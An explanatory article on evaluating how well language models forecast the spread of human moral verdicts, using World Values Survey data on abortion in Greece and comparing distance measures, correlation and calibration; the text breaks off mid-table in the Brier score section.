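# Measuring how well AI predicts the spread of human moral verdicts

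## What is being predicted, and the human data it is checked against

People disagree about whether acts such as abortion, divorce and cheating on taxes are ever justifiable, and the pattern of disagreement varies by act and by country. A population's verdict distribution is the share of its members who give each possible answer to a moral question. Survey researchers have measured these distributions for decades by interviewing people. More recently, researchers have begun testing whether a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can predict them.

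One reason for the interest is that surveys and experiments with people are slow and expensive. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated answers as a possible complement to human studies, or even a substitute for them. Another reason is concern about whose opinions a model reflects. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's answers with those of survey respondents country by country, because a model that over-represents some populations could spread their outlook at the expense of others. In both cases, the forecast concerns what people say when an interviewer asks them, and even a perfect forecast would not settle whether abortion, for example, is justifiable.

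### The World Values Survey

Researchers often check forecasts against human answers from the World Values Survey. Durmus and colleagues, for example, took 353 of their 2,556 questions from it. The survey grew out of the European Values Study in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, and national teams have since worked in more than 120 societies. The first wave of fieldwork ran from 1981 to 1984. The seventh, from 2017 to 2022, reached 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which describes the 2022 release. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to end in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*.

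One block of the questionnaire asks for moral verdicts. *World Values Survey 2005-2009, Wave 5* (Inglehart, Moreno and colleagues, 2021) documents a version in which the interviewer shows the respondent a card and asks whether each act in a list can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". Answers run from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The Greek documentation for wave 7 of the survey (2023) lists 19 acts, including dodging a bus fare, taking a bribe, divorce, euthanasia, the death penalty and a man beating his wife.

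Abortion in Greece will serve as the running example. These are the answers of all 1,200 Greek respondents in 2017, from the data file of the World Values Survey (2023):

| Answer | 1 (never) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (always) | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 294 | 87 | 80 | 74 | 223 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 52 | 76 | 21 |
| Share | 24.5% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 1.8% |

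A quarter of the sample rejected abortion outright. Almost a fifth chose 5, which is as close to neutral as the ten-point scale allows, since its midpoint falls between 5 and 6. No other answer reached 9%.

Turning these counts into a target for a forecaster requires small decisions about whom to count and how to weight them. Durmus and colleagues divide the number of people who chose an option by the number who answered the question. If the 21 Greeks without a numerical answer are excluded, the share for "never" rises from 24.5% to 24.9%. The counts above are unweighted, but diaNEOsis, the Greek non-profit organisation that commissioned the fieldwork, weights respondents in its report *World Values Survey Wave 7* (2018) so that the sample matches the population in age and education.

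The survey samples from everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship. Countries with a lower voting age may start at 16 or 17. National teams use probability sampling, selecting respondents at random so that each eligible person has a known chance of selection. They usually select areas first, then people within those areas. The Greek team did this in the autumn of 2017, sampling in proportion to population, and interviewed people at home using a paper questionnaire.

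For wave 7 the organisers required an effective sample of 1,200 in countries with more than two million inhabitants, 1,000 in smaller ones, and at least 1,500 in very large or diverse ones such as China and the United States. The effective sample is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. Neighbours tend to think alike, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than ten scattered across the country. The 1,200 Greek interviews are therefore probably only as precise as a simple random sample of somewhat fewer than 1,200 people.

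### Four targets

A forecaster of moral verdicts might be predicting any of four things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

The narrowest target is one person's exact answer. If a forecaster knows only that the respondent is Greek and answered in 2017, the best guess is "never", which will be wrong three times out of four. Details such as age or religion may improve the odds, but much of the difficulty remains because people of the same age and religion also disagree.

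A population's average is much easier to predict. The 1,179 Greeks who gave a number averaged 4.6, but nobody could tell from that average that a quarter of them gave the lowest possible answer, and a forecaster who predicts the average correctly may not know it either. Suppose there are two villages of ten people. In the first, five people answer 5 and five answer 6. In the second, five answer 1 and five answer 10. Both villages average 5.5, so a forecast of 5.5 is exactly right for both, even though the first is close to agreement and the second is about as divided as it could be.

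The full distribution distinguishes real countries with similar averages, as it does the villages. Russia's average on abortion in 2017, computed from the counts of the World Values Survey (2024), is also 4.6 and matches Greece's to the second decimal. Yet somewhat more Russians chose the two ends of the scale (27% "never" and 9% "always", against 25% and 6% in Greece, leaving out those who gave no number), while more Greeks chose 5. Egypt and Lebanon, both surveyed in 2018, differ more, though their averages are about 2.1 and 2.4. In Egypt, 67% of respondents answered "never" and only 2% chose the next step up, according to the World Values Survey (2023). In Lebanon, 48% answered "never" and another 20% chose the next step up, according to the World Values Survey (2024).

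People also disagree more about some acts than others. In the 2025 Greek survey, 75.6% of respondents said that stealing property is never justifiable (diaNEOsis, *World Values Survey Wave 8*, 2025). Anyone who knows that most people condemn theft can already predict most of that distribution. Answers about abortion are harder to predict because they cover the whole scale.

The last thing to predict is the difference between populations. According to counts from the World Values Survey (2023), Argentina averaged 3.6 on abortion in 2017, one point below Greece. A forecaster who predicts 5.6 for Argentina and 6.6 for Greece is two points too high on both averages but gets the gap exactly right. A second forecaster, who predicts 4.1 for both countries, misses each average by only half a point but finds no gap. Which forecast is better depends on its purpose. A company that wants to know how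 Greeks feel would prefer the second, and a sociologist who wants to rank societies would prefer the first.

The two populations may also be the same country at different dates. By 2025 the Greek average for abortion had risen to 6.3, according to diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026). The share answering "never" had fallen to 11%, and the share answering "always" had risen to 15.4%. A forecast for "Greeks" therefore has no single right answer unless it specifies a year.

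### How a language model yields a forecast

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually train it further, with examples and feedback, to follow instructions and answer questions, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Neither kind produces a verdict distribution unprompted, so the researcher needs a way to obtain one, called an elicitation method.

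Repeated sampling imitates the survey by asking the model the same question many times. The researcher might ask the abortion question 1,000 times, let the model pick each token at random according to its probability, and count the replies. If 250 of them are "1", the forecast for "never" is 25%. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the replies are practically identical every time, so nearly all of them count towards a single answer.

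The researcher can also read the token probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. If the model answers immediately with a single token, these probabilities match the distribution that repeated sampling at the standard temperature of 1 would converge to. This method can fail on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"), because some models split numbers into digits, so the token "1" could be the whole answer "1" or the start of "10". For base models, Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by relabelling the options with letters, each one token long.

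With instruction-tuned models they ask for stated proportions instead. The model writes out the percentages itself, in the form "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". This changes the task. In the first two methods the model produces one answer at a time, as a respondent would, and the spread comes from chance. Here the model has to describe a whole population, as a pollster would. (Hu and colleagues settled on the method after comparing it with token probabilities.)

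A persona tells the model whom to answer for. The simplest kind names only a country. Durmus and colleagues put "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" before the survey item. A researcher could also invent 1,200 Greeks whose ages, schooling and home regions match the census, ask the model to answer once as each of them, and count the replies. A persona still needs one of the other methods to collect the answer, and Durmus and colleagues recorded the model's probabilities over the options. They also asked the questions without naming a country. Those answers show the model's own leaning, which a researcher can compare with Greek or Russian opinion but which is hardly a forecast of either.

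### Noise from people, questions and samples

A forecast can differ from the survey figures because the forecast is bad or because the figures only roughly measure the population's verdicts. The figures are rough for three reasons.

Respondents themselves are one source of variation. Someone who answered 4 in September might well have answered 6 in October without noticing any change in their view. The World Values Survey cannot measure how often this happens, because it recruits new respondents for every wave. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never justified* (2025) describes the programme as a repeated cross-section. Measuring this variation requires a study that questions the same people again.

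For its international survey on morality, Pew Research Center (2026) offered the answer "morally unacceptable" in most countries but "morally wrong" in the United States. In most countries it also counted the replies of people who volunteered that it depends on the situation, but not in Australia or the United States. Part of any gap between Americans and everyone else may therefore come from the answer options. The interview method can also matter. In 2017 every Greek respondent answered an interviewer at home, while in 2025 some belonged to an online panel and answered on a screen, where it may be easier to admit to an unpopular view. The rise from 4.6 to 6.3 is probably too large for this change to explain all of it, but nobody can tell from the two surveys alone how much it explains.

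Sampling is the third source. Another 1,200 Greeks, drawn the same way in the same weeks, might easily have included 280 or 310 people who answered "never" instead of 294. The problem is worse for smaller groups. Respondents aged 18 to 24 made up 8.4% of the Greek sample in 2025, or about 100 people, so each one shifts the age group's figures by about a percentage point. Hu and colleagues left out groups that combine two traits, such as women aged 30 to 49, for this reason.

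A larger sample reduces chance error of this kind, but it doesn't correct the over-representation of some groups. The New Zealand team of the World Values Survey ran its wave 7 survey by post and expected from the start to hear from too many older people and too few younger ones. The organisers had raised the required sample from 1,000 to 1,200, which the team thought barely reduced the margin of error but added a good deal to printing and postage costs.

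## Mathematical analysis: distances between two distributions

To score a forecast, a researcher reduces two lists of percentages, the survey shares and the forecast of them, to one number. Researchers mostly use total variation distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence, Jensen-Shannon distance or Wasserstein distance. All four are zero when the lists match exactly, but they count mismatches differently, so the forecast that scores best on one measure may not score best on another.

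Suppose people judge an act on a four-point scale, and two forecasters predict how their answers divide:

| | Never justifiable | Rarely | Often | Always justifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast A | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Both forecasts misplace a fifth of the population. Forecast A puts those people one step away, at "rarely", while Forecast B puts them at the opposite end of the scale. Most readers would probably call B the worse forecast, but only Wasserstein distance gives the two different scores.

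### Four measures

In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i, qᵢ is the forecast of that share, and Σ means the sum over all answers.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Forecast A is 0.2 too low on the first answer and 0.2 too high on the second, so its total variation distance is half of 0.4, or 0.2. Forecast B has the same two errors in different places, so its distance is also 0.2. In each case, a fifth of the predicted responses would have to move to a different answer to make the forecast right. The distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the two distributions have no answer in common. Every misplaced response adds the same amount to the distance, wherever the forecast put it.

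Kullback-Leibler divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Forecast A gives "never" half its true share, which adds 0.4 × 1, and gives "rarely" twice its true share, which subtracts 0.2 × 1. The other answers add nothing, so the total is 0.2 bits, the same as for B. This measure is highest when a forecast gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. Swapping the people and the forecast in the formula usually changes the result.

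Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the lopsidedness by comparing each list with the midpoint between them, m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where mᵢ = ½ (pᵢ + qᵢ)

Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of this divergence. For forecast A, the midpoint is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). Each list diverges from it by 0.049 bits, and the square root of 0.049 is about 0.22. Forecast B has the same distance, because the formula does not depend on which answers are neighbours. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 to 1. An error of a given size adds more to the distance when one of the lists gives the answer a share close to zero. For example, predicting 5% for an answer that nobody gives adds more than predicting 45% for an answer that 40% give.

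Wasserstein distance does depend on the order of the answers. It uses cumulative shares, where Fⱼ is the share of people who chose answer j or a lower one, Gⱼ is the same share in the forecast, and K is the number of answers:

W(p, q) = Σ |Fⱼ − Gⱼ|, for j from 1 to K − 1

The people's cumulative shares are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A's are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, which differ only at the first answer, so A scores 0.2 steps. B's are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, each 0.2 too low, so B scores 0.6 steps. The score is the share of misplaced answers multiplied by the number of steps they would have to move, so longer moves raise it more. To compare scales of different lengths, researchers usually divide the score by the longest possible move, K − 1, which gives 0.07 for A and 0.20 for B.

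When all the errors are in the same direction, as they are here, the Wasserstein distance equals the error in the average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average but still add to the distance. The two villages described earlier, one with everyone at 5 or 6 and the other split between 1 and 10, have the same average, but the Wasserstein distance between them is four steps.

Total variation is a special case of Wasserstein distance, as Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. The two are equal when every pair of different answers is treated as 1 apart. Choosing between them therefore means deciding whether some answers are closer together than others, for example whether "rarely" is closer to "never" than "always" is.

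### How Jensen-Shannon distance became common

An early example from research on reading comprehension is *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), which presented ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new human judgements on each of 4,645 short problems. In two thirds of the problems, people decided whether one sentence followed from another. In the rest, they chose which of two events better explained what happened between the beginning and end of a short story. People often disagreed, so Nie and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with the whole distribution of human answers. They chose Jensen-Shannon distance as their main measure because it is symmetric, has fixed limits and meets the mathematical definition of a metric, and they also reported Kullback-Leibler divergence.

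In 2023 Durmus and colleagues applied Jensen-Shannon distance to GlobalOpinionQA, their collection of survey questions from Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey. For each question, they calculate the distance between the model's probabilities and a country's answers, then subtract it from 1 to get a similarity. They average these similarities over all questions to get the model's similarity to that country. On the four-point question, forecasts A and B would both score 0.78. They note that their method would also work with any other measure in place of Jensen-Shannon distance.

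OpinionQA, a benchmark of American survey questions that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues published in the same year, uses Wasserstein distance. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) gives its score for a question as 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the distance and N is the number of options. By that formula A scores 0.93 and B scores 0.80, so two of the best-known benchmarks in the field give different results on whether A is better than B.

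### Three ways to misread a score

The first mistake to avoid is confusing Jensen-Shannon divergence with its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. For forecast A the divergence is 0.049 and the distance is 0.22, so a reader who mistakes one for the other misjudges the error by a factor of more than four. Nie and colleagues use "JSD" for the distance, while *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses it for the divergence. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models of different sizes which of 300 airports a traveller would choose, and found divergences of 0.36 to 0.50 between the sizes, equivalent to distances of roughly 0.60 to 0.71.

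Taking the square root of the divergence never changes how two forecasts rank on a single question, but it can change how they rank on an average over several. Suppose one model has a divergence of 0.04 on each of two questions, while another has 0 on the first and 0.09 on the second. The first model has the lower average divergence (0.040 against 0.045), but the second has the lower average distance (0.15 against 0.20), because the square root reduces the weight of a single large error.

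A second source of confusion is the base of the logarithm. Forecast A's distance of 0.22 in base 2 becomes 0.18 with natural logarithms. This is easy to overlook in software, because packages differ both in the base they use and in whether they return the distance or the divergence. For the same pair of distributions, SciPy's Python function *jensenshannon* returns the distance with natural logarithms by default, 0.18. The R package philentropy uses base 2 by default, according to Quantargo's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, but a user on GitHub pointed out that what it calls a distance is really the divergence, so it gives 0.049. The function *jsd* in another R package, dlookr, returns the divergence with natural logarithms, 0.034.

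Switching from base-2 to natural logarithms multiplies every distance by about 0.83, so rankings stay the same. The base matters when comparing numbers from different papers or interpreting a similarity score as if it ran from 0 to 1. With natural logarithms, a score of 1 minus the distance cannot fall below about 0.17, even for two groups with no answers in common. Durmus and colleagues do not specify a base when they define their score.

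Zeros cause the third problem. Suppose forecast D is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), which predicts that nobody will answer "always". A fifth of people give that answer, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite because its formula divides by zero. With the people and the forecast swapped, the same formula gives 0.35 bits. Forecasts that rely on repeated sampling often contain such zeros by accident. If a model gives a particular answer 0.5% of the time, about six in ten runs of 100 samples will not include it.

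The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount to every share so that none is zero. The amount is arbitrary and largely determines the score. If a researcher replaces D's zero with one in a thousand, the divergence is 1.3 bits. With one in a million, it is 3.3 bits, though the forecast has hardly changed. Jensen-Shannon distance is much less sensitive to the amount, because the midpoint is never zero where either list has a positive share. D's distance is 0.34 without smoothing and 0.33 with one in a thousand. Total variation and Wasserstein distance need no smoothing.

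The results of Nie and colleagues show a similar contrast, even without any exact zeros. On the story problems, the language model BERT-base had an average Kullback-Leibler divergence of 3.80 from the human answers, about nine times the 0.41 for a guess that gave both options equal probability. The Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.32 for both. BERT-base was probably very confident on some problems where many people chose the other option, and there is no upper limit on how much such a miss can add to the average Kullback-Leibler divergence.

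### Current practice

Many studies from 2025 and 2026 choose the measure to suit the question. Williams and colleagues compared a small language model with the World Values Survey on 193 questions. They used normalised Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers and total variation for the rest, then averaged the results. Both measures run from 0 to 1, but a given value does not mean the same thing on each.

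LeWiDi, a competition in predicting how people disagree about language, made almost the same choice. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) scored ratings of sarcasm and paraphrase by Wasserstein distance. For unordered labels it used Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance and so runs from 0 to 2. Earlier rounds had used cross-entropy, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence plus an amount that depends on how divided people are, so even a perfect forecast of the four-point question would score 1.92 bits. The organisers dropped cross-entropy after Rizzi and colleagues (2024) showed that it behaves counterintuitively.

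Other studies use both Wasserstein distance and Jensen-Shannon distance. Yang (2025) does so in *Reward Model Perspectives*, a study of the models that developers use to grade a language model's answers during training. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) compares predicted and surveyed characteristics of each party's voters. It uses Jensen-Shannon distance for gender and Wasserstein distance for age and income, because Jensen-Shannon distance does not reflect how far a forecast has shifted along the scale.

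Some papers do not separate the two kinds of question. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* applies Jensen-Shannon divergence to both agreement scales and unordered answers. It also uses the chi-square divergence, the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ, which likewise ignores order and gives forecasts A and B the same score of 0.3. Czolgowski and Iyasele use only normalised Wasserstein distance for their comparison with the World Values Survey. They call the OpinionQA formula the standard metric in the field, which is hard to accept given how many different measures recent papers use.

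Another option is to average two distances. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) scored three small models on 158 OpinionQA questions about gender, using normalised Wasserstein distance, Jensen-Shannon distance and the average of the two. They wanted the average to reflect the order of the answers without depending on it entirely, since only about 40% of OpinionQA's questions have clearly ordered answers.

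### When the measures rank forecasts differently

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance usually rank forecasts in the same order. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence for seven comparisons, including four single models, a combination of models and a random baseline. Apart from ties, the two measures give all seven the same ranking.

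They can part company over rare answers. A total variation of 0.2 is compatible with any Jensen-Shannon distance from about 0.17 to 0.45, depending on how empty the affected answers are. Forecast D, which leaves out "always", shows this when set beside B. A further forecast, C, predicts (0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2) and so puts 30% of people one step too high:

| Forecast | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler (bits) | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein (steps) |
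|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% of people one step too high | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| B: 20% of people three steps too high | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| C: 30% of people one step too high | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| D: 20% of people three steps too low | 0.20 | infinite | 0.34 | 0.6 |

B and D tie on total variation and Wasserstein distance, but B does better on Jensen-Shannon distance because it gives every answer some probability. That is a good reason to prefer Jensen-Shannon distance when checking whether a model overlooks minority views. However, rare answers can dominate the result, and Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that this sensitivity may exaggerate the difference between two distributions.

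The distances conflict more sharply over B and C. B scores better on total variation, Kullback-Leibler divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance because it misplaces fewer people, but C scores better on Wasserstein distance because it misplaces them by less. The same conflict will occur whenever one forecast makes a few large errors and another makes many small ones.

The Greek answers on abortion give a more realistic case. Leaving out those who gave no number, here is how three crude forecasts compare with the 2017 survey:

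| Forecast for Greece | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein (steps) | Wasserstein, divided by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for each of the ten answers | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Everyone answers 1 ("never") | 0.75 | 0.74 | 3.6 | 0.40 |
| Everyone answers 5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2.4 | 0.27 |

The forecast "everyone answers 1" scores better than "everyone answers 5" on total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance, because more Greeks answered 1 than 5. Wasserstein distance reverses the order, because 5 is closer to most of the other answers. In general, if a forecast must put everyone on one answer, choosing the most common answer minimizes total variation, while choosing the median (the middle answer when all responses are sorted) minimizes Wasserstein distance.

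This matters in practice because language models sometimes put nearly everyone on one answer. Williams and colleagues found that prompting a model with a persona often had this effect. If that answer is near the middle of the scale, the forecast can still score fairly well on normalised Wasserstein distance. A forecast that everyone answers 5 would score 0.73 out of 1 on the OpinionQA formula, even though it predicts no disagreement on one of the most divisive questions in the survey. Its total variation distance of 0.81 shows the error much more clearly.

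There is a strong case for using Wasserstein distance on moral questions with a scale. Someone who answers 4 on abortion is closer in outlook to someone who answers 5 than to someone who answers 10, and a measure that ignores this loses much of the information in the survey. Czolgowski and Iyasele make the same point about agreement scales, where predicting "agree" for someone who strongly agrees is a smaller mistake than predicting "strongly disagree".

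The weak point of Wasserstein distance is the assumption that all steps on the scale are equally wide. "Never justifiable" may be a different kind of answer from the rest, because it rules out every exception. The Egyptian answers on abortion are consistent with this, since most people chose "never" and hardly anyone chose the next point up. For people like these, moving from 1 to 2 could be a bigger change than moving from 5 to 6. The formula can allow for unequal steps. *ChronoCulture* (2026), a study of whether models know how a culture's answers have changed over time, multiplies each cumulative difference by the width of its step. On the four-point scale, B would rank above C instead of below it if the step from "never" to "rarely" were more than four times as wide as each of the others. Nobody knows the true widths, so researchers could check whether a ranking stays the same under several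 plausible choices.

For other questions, the order of the answers is doubtful. One OpinionQA item asks when a woman who wants a top job in business should have children: early in her career, once she is established, or not at all. Merzlyakova and colleagues point out that the dataset numbers these answers 1, 2 and 3, as if having no children were one step further along the same scale. Answers such as "no difference" are placed at the midpoint of the scale, and refusals have no position on it. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance can include all of these answers without ordering them.

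In the same study, which of two models came closer to the American public depended on the distance measure. When the models answered in their own words, Mistral 7B was closer by Wasserstein distance (0.249 against 0.272 for Llama 3.1 8B), while Llama was closer by Jensen-Shannon distance (0.475 against 0.508). The two models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure. Refusals may explain part of this reversal, because Merzlyakova and colleagues counted them in the Jensen-Shannon distance but not in the Wasserstein distance.

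Llama had the slightly better composite score, 0.373 to 0.379, though here the intervals overlap. Weighting the two measures equally does not give them equal influence, because Jensen-Shannon distances tend to be larger than normalised Wasserstein distances. In this format they made up about two thirds of the composite. Forecasts B and C show the same effect. B has the slightly better composite, 0.21 to 0.22, although its Wasserstein distance is twice as large. An average is convenient for ranking models, but it hides the kind of error each model makes, and reporting both numbers takes only one more column. For a ten-point moral question, Wasserstein distance in steps together with total variation would show how many answers the forecast misplaced and how far it misplaced them.

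None of these measures comes with a threshold for a good forecast. In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) argue that middling values are hard to interpret and that the choice of measure can be arbitrary. They propose a permutation test instead. It pools the human and model answers, reshuffles them many times into two groups of the original sizes, and checks how often the reshuffled groups differ at least as much as the original groups. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the test rejected a match on at least three quarters of 498 contentious questions in every demographic group. With enough answers, however, the test will reject a forecast whose errors are too small to matter. It also still requires a choice of statistic, and Hong and colleagues tried two.

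A simpler aid is to compare the score with reference points. The equal-shares forecast for Greece uses no knowledge of Greeks or abortion, yet it would score 0.90 on the OpinionQA formula and 0.77 on GlobalOpinionQA's, with base-2 logarithms. A model that scored 0.90 on the OpinionQA formula might therefore have learned nothing about Greek opinion. This is one reason Hu and colleagues rescale total variation against an equal-shares guess in *SimBench*. The best attainable score is also rarely perfect, because even two random samples of the same population will differ somewhat. The study of German debates reports both kinds of reference point for its most detailed labels. Total variation was 0.75 for the random baseline and 0.49 for the combined models, which is close to the 0.45 between groups of human annotators.

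## Mathematical analysis: correlation, calibration and scores for single answers

Distances such as total variation compare a forecast with a survey one question at a time. Many studies instead report a correlation, which measures whether the forecasts rise and fall with the survey figures across a set of questions or societies. Other studies have answers from only one person, or four or five people, for each question, and a distance can then rate a worse forecast above a better one.

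### What correlation leaves out

Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here xᵢ is the measured approval in society i, yᵢ is the forecast, and a bar marks an average. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. Spearman (rank) correlation applies the same formula to ranks (lowest, second lowest and so on), so it is 1 whenever the forecaster puts the societies in the right order.

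Suppose a forecaster predicts the share of people who approve of an act in four societies:

| | Society 1 | Society 2 | Society 3 | Society 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True approval | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Forecast | 45% | 48% | 51% | 54% |
| Error (points) | 35 | 18 | 1 | 16 |

The forecasts put the societies in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is also 1, because every forecast equals 43.5 plus 0.15 times the true figure. Yet the forecasts are off by 17.5 points on average. Someone who knew only the overall average and answered 40% for every society would be off by 20 points, so the forecasts reduce the error by only 2.5 points despite their perfect ranking.

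Splitting up the mean squared error shows where the information went:

mean squared error = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (sₓ − s_y)² + 2 sₓ s_y (1 − r)

where sₓ and s_y are the standard deviations of the true figures and the forecasts. In the example the three terms are about 90, 361 and 0. Correlation appears only in the last one. It ignores the first term, which comes from forecasts that are too high on average, and the second, which comes from compression (here the forecasts have only 0.15 times the true spread).

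The Pearson and rank correlations differ when the points follow a curve or one point is extreme. Forecasts of 45, 46, 47 and 90% would still have a rank correlation of 1, but a Pearson correlation of 0.80. Neither correlation means much with only four societies, because a forecaster who ordered them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them perfectly.

In practice, correlation and error can rank models differently. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, had 727 Americans rate 144 short moral scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral), and asked four language models for ratings too. GPT-5's ratings had the highest correlation with the human averages (0.97), but Qwen-3-32B had the lowest mean squared error (0.57, against 1.00 for GPT-5). On questions about family values, GPT-4.1 had a higher correlation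 than Llama 3.3 70B but also a larger squared error.

### Across questions and across populations

A correlation also depends on what the researcher lines up. Here a forecaster predicts the share of people who approve of three acts in two invented societies:

| | Stealing | Abortion | Divorce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A, survey | 2% | 30% | 60% |
| Society A, forecast | 5% | 45% | 70% |
| Society B, survey | 4% | 50% | 80% |
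| Society B, forecast | 5% | 40% | 65% |

Across the three acts, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.99 with the survey in society A and nearly 1 in society B. But the forecaster predicts that A is more permissive than B on abortion and divorce, and the survey shows the reverse. The correlation across all six pairs is still 0.93.

A high correlation is easier to get across questions within one population than across populations on one question, because verdicts usually vary more between acts than between societies. Almost everyone condemns stealing and far fewer people condemn divorce, and a model can learn this from ordinary text without knowing anything about a particular country. A researcher can raise the correlation further by adding obviously cruel or obviously kind acts. A correlation across populations on one question depends only on differences between societies, since the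 act stays the same.

Pooled figures are therefore hard to interpret. Dillion and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 across the American scenarios, against 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama when they pooled 36 family questions from 32 countries. It would be tempting to blame the countries for the drop. However, when they averaged each question over all the countries, the correlations across questions were still only 0.68 and 0.52. Much of the drop probably comes from the questions, which are closer together than scenarios that run from extremely immoral to extremely moral. (Noise in the human averages lowers a correlation too, even for a perfect forecaster.)

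### Three meanings of calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a forecaster who is calibrated if it snows on 90% of the days when they forecast a 90% chance of snow. In work on moral verdicts, researchers use the word for at least three comparisons.

In the kind of calibration closest to the weather example, a researcher collects every case where the model predicted that about 30% of people would give some answer, and checks whether about 30% did. The forecaster of the four societies fails this check badly, since only 10% of people approved where it forecast 45%.

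Calibration can also apply to the amount of disagreement, meaning that the predicted spread of answers, such as their standard deviation, matches the measured spread. A model might correctly predict that euthanasia divides people more than theft does but fail to predict which side of the euthanasia question has the majority.

The last comparison is between a model's stated confidence and its error. If a model rates its confidence from 1 to 7, its errors should be smaller when it answers 7. This confidence is different from a prediction of consensus, though the two are easy to confuse. A forecaster can be very sure that opinion on abortion divides evenly, yet quite unsure whether 2% or 12% of people approve of bribery.

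Dillion and colleagues tested the last two separately. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated at 0.53 with the measured values, while its confidence was almost uncorrelated with the size of its errors in predicting average ratings. Calibration strictly requires more than correlation, because estimates that were all double the measured values could still have a correlation of 1 with them.

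The standard test of a classifier's calibration is also misleading where people disagree. It treats the majority's answer as correct and checks how often the model's preferred answer matches it. Suppose opinion divides 60/40 on each of 100 questions and a model predicts that split exactly every time. Its preferred answer matches the majority on all 100, so it would appear badly underconfident on this test even though every forecast was exactly right. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) proposes comparing the model with the full distribution of human answers on each question.

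### Calibrated and useless

Comparing question by question matters because calibration on average is easy to achieve. Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that a forecaster who always states the overall average is calibrated, but few people would find the forecast informative. Such a forecast gets a worse Brier score than a calibrated forecast that distinguishes between questions.

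For a yes/no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the forecast is 0.4 and the respondent approves, the score is 0.36. If the respondent disapproves, it is 0.16. Lower is better. The average over many respondents splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the overall share of people who approve. If people are grouped by forecast, resolution is the variance of the observed shares between groups. Reliability is the average squared gap between a forecast and the observed share in its group, so a lower value is better, despite the name.

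With equal numbers of respondents from each of the four societies, four forecasters would score as follows:

| Forecasts for societies 1 to 4 | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
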